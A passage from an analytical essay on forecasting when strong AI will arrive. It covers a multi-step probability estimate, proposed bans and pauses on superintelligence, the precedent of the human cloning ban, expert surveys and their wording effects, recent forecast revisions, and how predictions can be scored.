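Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made a much more pessimistic forecast of "transformative AGI" in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. They define the term as AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale. They divided the development of such AI into steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the necessary steps before it had succeeded.

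| Step | Estimate for 2043 | Effect of allowing more time |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | Eases |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% | Eases |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Eases, unless chips stop improving |
| People build cheap, capable robots | 60% | Eases |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | Eases |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | More chances for a ban, but also for its repeal |
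| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | More chances for a delay, but time to resume |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | More wars, but time to rebuild |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | More pandemics, but time to recover |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | More depressions, but time to recover |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%, mostly because the first five multiply to about 1%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say the short timeline constrains many of the steps, and they expect substantially higher probabilities after 2043.

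The last five probabilities multiply to 38%, which leaves a 62% chance that something derails progress. That figure includes temporary delays, so it isn't the risk of a permanent stop. For instance, they assume that a depression occurs about once in 200 years and has a 50% chance of delaying AGI past 2043. A depression that postponed AGI from 2040 to 2050 would count as a derailment because AGI would miss their deadline, but it would make no difference to a forecast for 2200.

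The ceiling depends heavily on how many derailments are permanent. A 62% chance of derailment over 20 years is almost 5% a year. With a 2% yearly chance of strong AI, the ceiling would be about 30% if every derailment were permanent and about 95% if one in fifty were.

They also expect the dangers to change as AGI approaches. Engineered pandemics become a greater threat, while natural ones become less of a threat. Governments become more likely to regulate as people fear for their jobs, and a country may attack a rival that seems about to gain AGI. If the yearly chances of success and of a permanent stop both doubled, one or the other would probably happen sooner, but the chance of ever reaching AGI would stay the same.

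However, some of these derailments could only happen after somebody had built strong AI, such as Russia reacting after the United States invents AGI, or an expensive superintelligent system warning people to slow down. Such events might keep AI from transforming the economy, but strong AI in the sense used here would already exist.

Readers on forums such as LessWrong often object that this way of forecasting commits the "multiple-stage fallacy", because almost anything looks improbable once someone has divided it into enough uncertain steps. In a standard example from 2015, the statistician Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at roughly 2%, after listing six stages and giving him about even odds at each. The method goes wrong if a forecaster overlooks other routes to the result, or forgets that success at one stage makes success at the next more likely.

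Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this. They concede that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", but think they avoided both mistakes. Their steps do not require any particular kind of algorithm, and they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than we do today.

Their defence is only partly convincing, because a single cause could make all the technical steps easier. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI speeds up engineering so much that each of the first five steps becomes 90% likely. The total probability then rises from 0.4% to almost 5%, even if the chances of derailment stay the same. They would answer that their conditional estimates already allow for this. But they were also pessimistic about AI rapidly improving chips, and a reader who disagrees has to revise several factors together, which is hard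 to do by adjusting them one at a time.

### Giving up strong AI by choice

People could also decide not to build strong AI. According to Bostrom, for humanity to give up further technological development, enough people would have to oppose it to overcome the incentives to continue. The decision would have to apply everywhere, so that no country or underground movement could carry on. It would also have to be permanent, with no reversal even after tens of thousands of years.

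He adds that enforcement must not change human life as radically as the technology would have. Worldwide mind control, for example, would not preserve the human condition. The equivalent problem for strong AI would be a ban that only strong AI could enforce.

The conditions are hard to meet, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. If ten countries could build strong AI and each had a 1% chance every year of abandoning an agreement, the chance that all ten would still belong to it after a decade would be only 37%. A single worldwide ban with a 1% yearly chance of repeal would have the same chance of lasting a century, and a 5% chance of lasting three centuries. To have even odds of lasting a thousand years, its yearly chance of repeal would have to be below 0.07%. Any ban with a constant chance of repeal would almost certainly end eventually. A ban could become permanent if the chance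 of repeal kept shrinking, as it might if opposition to strong AI hardened into a taboo.

Bostrom sets the standard this high because he is asking whether technology could stay on a plateau forever. The standard is much lower for someone who doubts only that strong AI will come within three centuries, since a ban would have to last only that long.

### What people are proposing now

Slowing AI down already has some public support. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll from early October in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. But people who want slower progress may not want it to stop.

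The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has safety rules in place, and would permanently prohibit superintelligence. Their summary of the bill defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, so despite its name, the permanent ban would cover strong AI.

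The bill would also cover some of the steps towards superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary, it would outlaw any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits. One of these is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the bill's sponsors have said that current models can automate research.

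The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Even if it passed, it would not meet Bostrom's conditions. It would bind only people under American jurisdiction, although it would commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through agreements and export controls, and a later Congress could repeal it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) he opposes a permanent ban by one country. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, which would be a delay because it would apply only until people have better control of the situation.

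The 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) seek a delay at most. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They want an "option to buy time" but do not ask anyone to use it yet.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the signatories, has since gone further and called for companies to slow down. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström calls this hopelessly inadequate for safety. Six such waits would add up to twelve weeks, too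 little to visibly change a forecast over decades, let alone centuries.

People who want much longer delays usually say when development should resume. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown that would last many years. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would hold off superintelligence until people could develop it safely.

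The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe, as well as strong public support. Supporters describe the ban as conditional, but it could last indefinitely if scientists never reached that consensus.

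### The precedent of human cloning

Human cloning is probably the best evidence that people can hold back from a technology for a long time. In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned human cloning, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it. In 2018 scientists in Shanghai reported that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method. Yet almost thirty years after the Dolly announcement, nobody is known to have cloned a person, even though there is no world government or global surveillance system to prevent it.

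Strong AI might even be easier to police as long as it requires huge data centres and chips that few companies can make, but that advantage could shrink quickly. If better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed for a given result tenfold every two years, the pace Todd reported, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 1,000 in four years. To stay effective, a ban on large data centres would also have to restrict research on algorithms, which is much easier to hide than a data centre.

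The comparison also makes restraint look more likely than it is, because few people have much to gain from cloning a human. A cloned child would give no country a military advantage, and most people who want children have other ways to have them. AI is different because companies expect enormous profits from it and governments fear that rivals will get it first. Similar restraint has already failed once in a field where scientists saw more to gain. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, despite a broad scientific consensus against doing so. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

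Thirty years is also a short record. Laplace's rule, though crude, gives the restraint on cloning even odds of lasting another thirty years and a 9% chance of lasting another 300. A single violation would also matter less for cloning than for strong AI. If someone secretly cloned a child, other countries could keep their bans and the practice might remain very rare. But a ban on strong AI is meant to stop anyone from ever building it, so it would fail the first time someone did so in secret.

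## What forecasters' numbers show about short and long horizons

Survey organisers often tell respondents to set aside wars and anything else that might end AI research. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked 549 people when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is somewhat less than strong AI. The 170 people who replied in 2012 and 2013 had to assume "that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They named the years by which the probability of such a machine existing would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

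Respondents had to assume that research would continue, so their answers aren't evidence that it will. Including the risk that it stops lowers their estimates. The most-cited researchers in the poll gave a 90% probability of strong AI by 2070. With a 0.5% chance each year that research stops permanently (an invented figure), that falls to about 78%.

### The yearly chances behind the dates

The largest group in the poll was 72 people from a conference on artificial general intelligence, who also expected strong AI earliest. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, whom Müller and Bostrom had found on a list of the field's hundred most-cited authors. We can calculate yearly chances from the dates these experts gave in 2013.

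| Summary of the 29 experts' answers | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Yearly chance up to the 10% date | From 10% to 50% | From 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medians | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| Means | 2034 | 2072 | 2168 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.7% |

The median forecasts imply that the probability that nobody has succeeded is 90% in 2024, 50% in 2050 and 10% in 2070. If nobody has succeeded yet, the chance of success each year is therefore about 2% before 2050 and about 8% in the twenty years after. Most of this rise disappears when the means are used instead, so the medians are weaker evidence for a rising yearly chance than they seem. The means are later because a few researchers gave very late dates, which hardly affect the medians.

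Neither row is anyone's actual forecast. The researcher with the median 10% date may not be the one with the median 90% date, and combining their answers can produce a pattern that most respondents reject. Here is an invented example with three people:

| | 10% after | 50% after | 90% after | Yearly chance from 10% to 50% | From 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 years | 20 years | 80 years | 6% | 3% |
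| Ben | 5 years | 40 years | 200 years | 1.7% | 1% |
| Carla | 20 years | 60 years | 70 years | 1.5% | 15% |
| Medians | 10 years | 40 years | 80 years | 2% | 4% |

Anna and Ben both expect the yearly chance to fall after the 50% date, but the yearly chance calculated from the medians doubles. So the 8% in the real poll is only weak evidence that any of the 29 experts expected such a steep rise.

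### People who answered "never"

Respondents were asked to assume that science continues, and could choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". Two of the 170 said the probability would never reach 10%, seven said it would never reach 50%, and 28 (16.5%) said it would never reach 90%.

Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their averages. That hardly affects the 50% dates, but it matters for the 90% date, which had a median of 2075 across all the groups. Counting "never" as later than any year moves that median past 2075.

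The true share of doubters may be higher, because people who consider the idea confused are less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. Dreyfus, who gave a keynote at one of the conferences, refused to respond to what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other non-respondents for answers, and three replied. They found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three replies are far too few to show whether they did.

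An earlier poll, which they reprint, had many more doubters. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, 41% of 123 participants said that machines would never simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Another 41% said it would take more than fifty years. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a much higher standard than doing most jobs, and some people may have taken it to include consciousness, so the two polls don't show that experts became more confident between 2006 and 2013.

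### Two wordings and a gap of seventy years

The research project AI Impacts has run a larger survey several times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest wave, from 2024, which covers people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading AI journals. One of its forecasts has already failed badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. VentureBeat reported that AI systems helped to prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, less than two years after the survey.

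That error suggests that the same researchers' dates for strong AI may also be too late. The evidence is only moderately strong, because AI has improved fastest at work like mathematics, and a proof is much easier to check than how well someone managed for a year.

The 2023 wave best illustrates how much a question's wording can matter. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concerned what is feasible, whether or not employers would adopt it.

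The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but it didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

Before asking about full automation, Grace and colleagues had the second group, but not the first, consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing the hardest case may have made full automation seem further off. It is also possible that the first group never thought about such cases and gave dates that are too early.

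The gap appears in more than one year's survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first wave, noted that researchers expected full automation much later for labour than for tasks. They gave full automation of labour a 50% chance within 122 years, or by about 2138. The corresponding date was 2164 in the 2022 wave and 2116 a year later, a drop of 48 years. Over the same period, the date for tasks fell by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047.

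In the 2023 wave, the 10% dates were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. The implied yearly chance for tasks is about 3% both before and after 2027. For occupations, it is about 0.8% before 2037 and 0.7% after. Both rates are nearly constant, as in the simplest argument from time. If they stayed constant, the cumulative probability would reach 99% around 2180 for tasks and around 2640 for occupations, so the date of near certainty depends heavily on which survey question is used.

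Extending the numbers that far goes well beyond what respondents said. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a smooth probability distribution to each person's answers and combine the distributions, and both steps involve judgment calls. Because the probabilities in a distribution over future years add up to 100%, the fitted curve must approach certainty unless the analyst reserves some probability for "never". The curve's rise towards 100% over the centuries may therefore reflect the fitting method rather than the experts' beliefs.

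### How forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts concern much shorter periods. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress. His median year for AGI was 2027 in January 2025, and by August it had moved to the end of 2029. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which followed news articles about the group's revisions, describes such changes as gradual.

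Forecasts for a related milestone, the "Automated Coder", have since moved earlier. AI Futures Project defines this as an AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. By then, the group had added other methods to a model based on METR's time horizons and felt somewhat more confident.

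Progress in 2025 explains some of the shifts in forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had seen fairly compelling arguments that AI would improve very fast that year, perhaps reaching a time horizon of eight hours by August. He found that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps. The much longer time horizons of 2026 then led forecasters to expect strong AI sooner.

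Experts still disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 to collect forecasts in repeated waves. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. These experts had seen the same public evidence, and the event was well defined and at most fifteen years away. They are unlikely to agree more about strong AI over three centuries.

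Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, made the boldest recent forecast. On November 25, 2026, he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, so it may require less capability than strong AI.

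### What happens to the yearly chance after 2030

A forecast for a single date doesn't show whether the yearly chance later rises or falls. Legg's 65% estimate covers only about 13 months, which works out at roughly 62% a year. If that rate continued, Minimal AGI would be 98% likely by the end of 2030. But he need not expect it to continue, because reaching 2028 without Minimal AGI would suggest an obstacle he had underestimated. The remaining 35% could fall mostly in 2028 and 2029, be spread over a century, or include some chance of never. Kokotajlo's medians also don't show how the later probability is spread, and the milestone in his recent updates is also short of strong AI.

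Two dates can show whether a forecaster expects the yearly chance of strong AI to change. If the yearly chance is constant, the 90% date is about 3.3 times as far away as the 50% date, because the chance that strong AI has not yet arrived must halve about 3.3 times to fall from 100% to 10%. If the 90% date is further away than that, the yearly chance must be lower, on average, after the 50% date than before it.

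Someone who gives strong AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years should therefore either give it a 90% chance within about 17 years or accept that the yearly chance will fall. Many people with short timelines would probably accept that it will fall. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down a date, and that people should spread their probability over a wide range. He notes in the abstract that forecasts by experts and online communities consistently have heavy tails. Even people with short timelines give a significant probability to transformative AI coming much later.

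In statistics, a heavy tail means that the probability that an event still hasn't happened falls more slowly than it would under any constant yearly chance. If a forecaster gives strong AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years and a 90% chance within fifty, the yearly chance averages 13% for the first five years and about 3.5% for the next 45. Wiblin and Todd expect growth in compute to slow, which is one reason the yearly chance might fall, and Davidson's central estimates also imply a decline after 2030. But a forecaster who expects no slowdown can get the same pattern by being unsure whether current methods are enough, since early failures would then be evidence that they aren't.

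When a forecast has a heavy tail, its cumulative probability can approach 100%, as it does under Laplace's rule, or level off at 90%. To know which, we would need the forecaster's probability that strong AI never arrives, or at least the probability that it arrives by a date such as 2300.

### Whether "eventually" can be tested

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked at how well people had done when they did give dates. They took 95 predictions of human-level AI from a database going back to 1950 and reduced each to a single year, for example by using the midpoint of a range.

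The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of the prediction, as did 13 of the 33 by journalists and other non-experts. Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed, and those showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise seemed to add nothing. They also rejected a popular theory that people predict AI for about the end of their own lives, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

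The database probably overstates optimism. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the study, suspect that people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to make public predictions. A scientist who expected no AI for 200 years had little reason to publish that view. The record is therefore stronger evidence against confident dates than against experts in general.

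A forecaster can avoid joining that list of failures by leaving out the date. Critics object that "somebody will build strong AI eventually" can then never be shown false, because believers can always ask for more time if it hasn't happened by 2100 or by 3000. A single success would refute the claim that nobody will ever build strong AI, but repeated failure couldn't confirm it unless something such as extinction permanently ended the attempts.

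Predicting that strong AI will arrive "eventually" is still meaningful, and people can have good grounds for it, such as the existence of brains. But Armstrong and Sotala point out that adding caveats to a prediction makes it more likely to be true while ruling out fewer possible futures. The same applies to "eventually", which rules out so little that we learn almost nothing from the fact that it hasn't been proven false.

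Forecasters can answer the objection by attaching probabilities to dates, which lets other people score their predictions. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If Minimal AGI arrives before 2028, Legg will score 0.12 for his 65% forecast, and a sceptic who said 20% will score 0.64. If it doesn't, Legg will score 0.42 and the sceptic 0.04. One result could be luck, so a fair comparison needs many predictions by the same people.

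Todd scored about eighteen months of such predictions in October 2026 and found that most had underestimated the pace of AI progress. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments, underestimated AI the most. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they predicted six months, people should have expected six to eighteen.

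Only one of the five settled predictions in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) came true. The other four, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, were all too early. These results appear to conflict with Todd's, but they roughly fit because the site picks the "loudest" predictions, and most of these came from AI company leaders.

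A good forecasting record over two years gives only limited support to a forecast over two hundred, because the longer forecast may depend on an unexpected insight. Armstrong and Sotala found that people predict progress fairly well when it takes steady work, but badly when it needs such an insight. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought probably wouldn't be solved soon because it had been open for so long. The machine-verified proof came fourteen years later, in November 2026. Ord gives a similar warning in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, which lists fourteen mistakes. The first is to assume that AI research is only "hill-climbing", or a series of small improvements. Accurate predictions of benchmark scores show skill at forecasting steady progress, but they tell us little about whether strong AI needs a missing insight, or how long people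 would take to find it.

Even perfect scoring is very slow to distinguish between long-run views. Suppose one forecaster thinks strong AI has a constant 2% chance of arriving each year and will eventually arrive. Another gives a 30% probability that strong AI is impossible, but agrees about the 2% if it is possible. Ten years without success would favour the second forecaster by odds of only 1.07 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Fifty years would raise the odds to 1.5 to 1, and a century to about 3 to 1.
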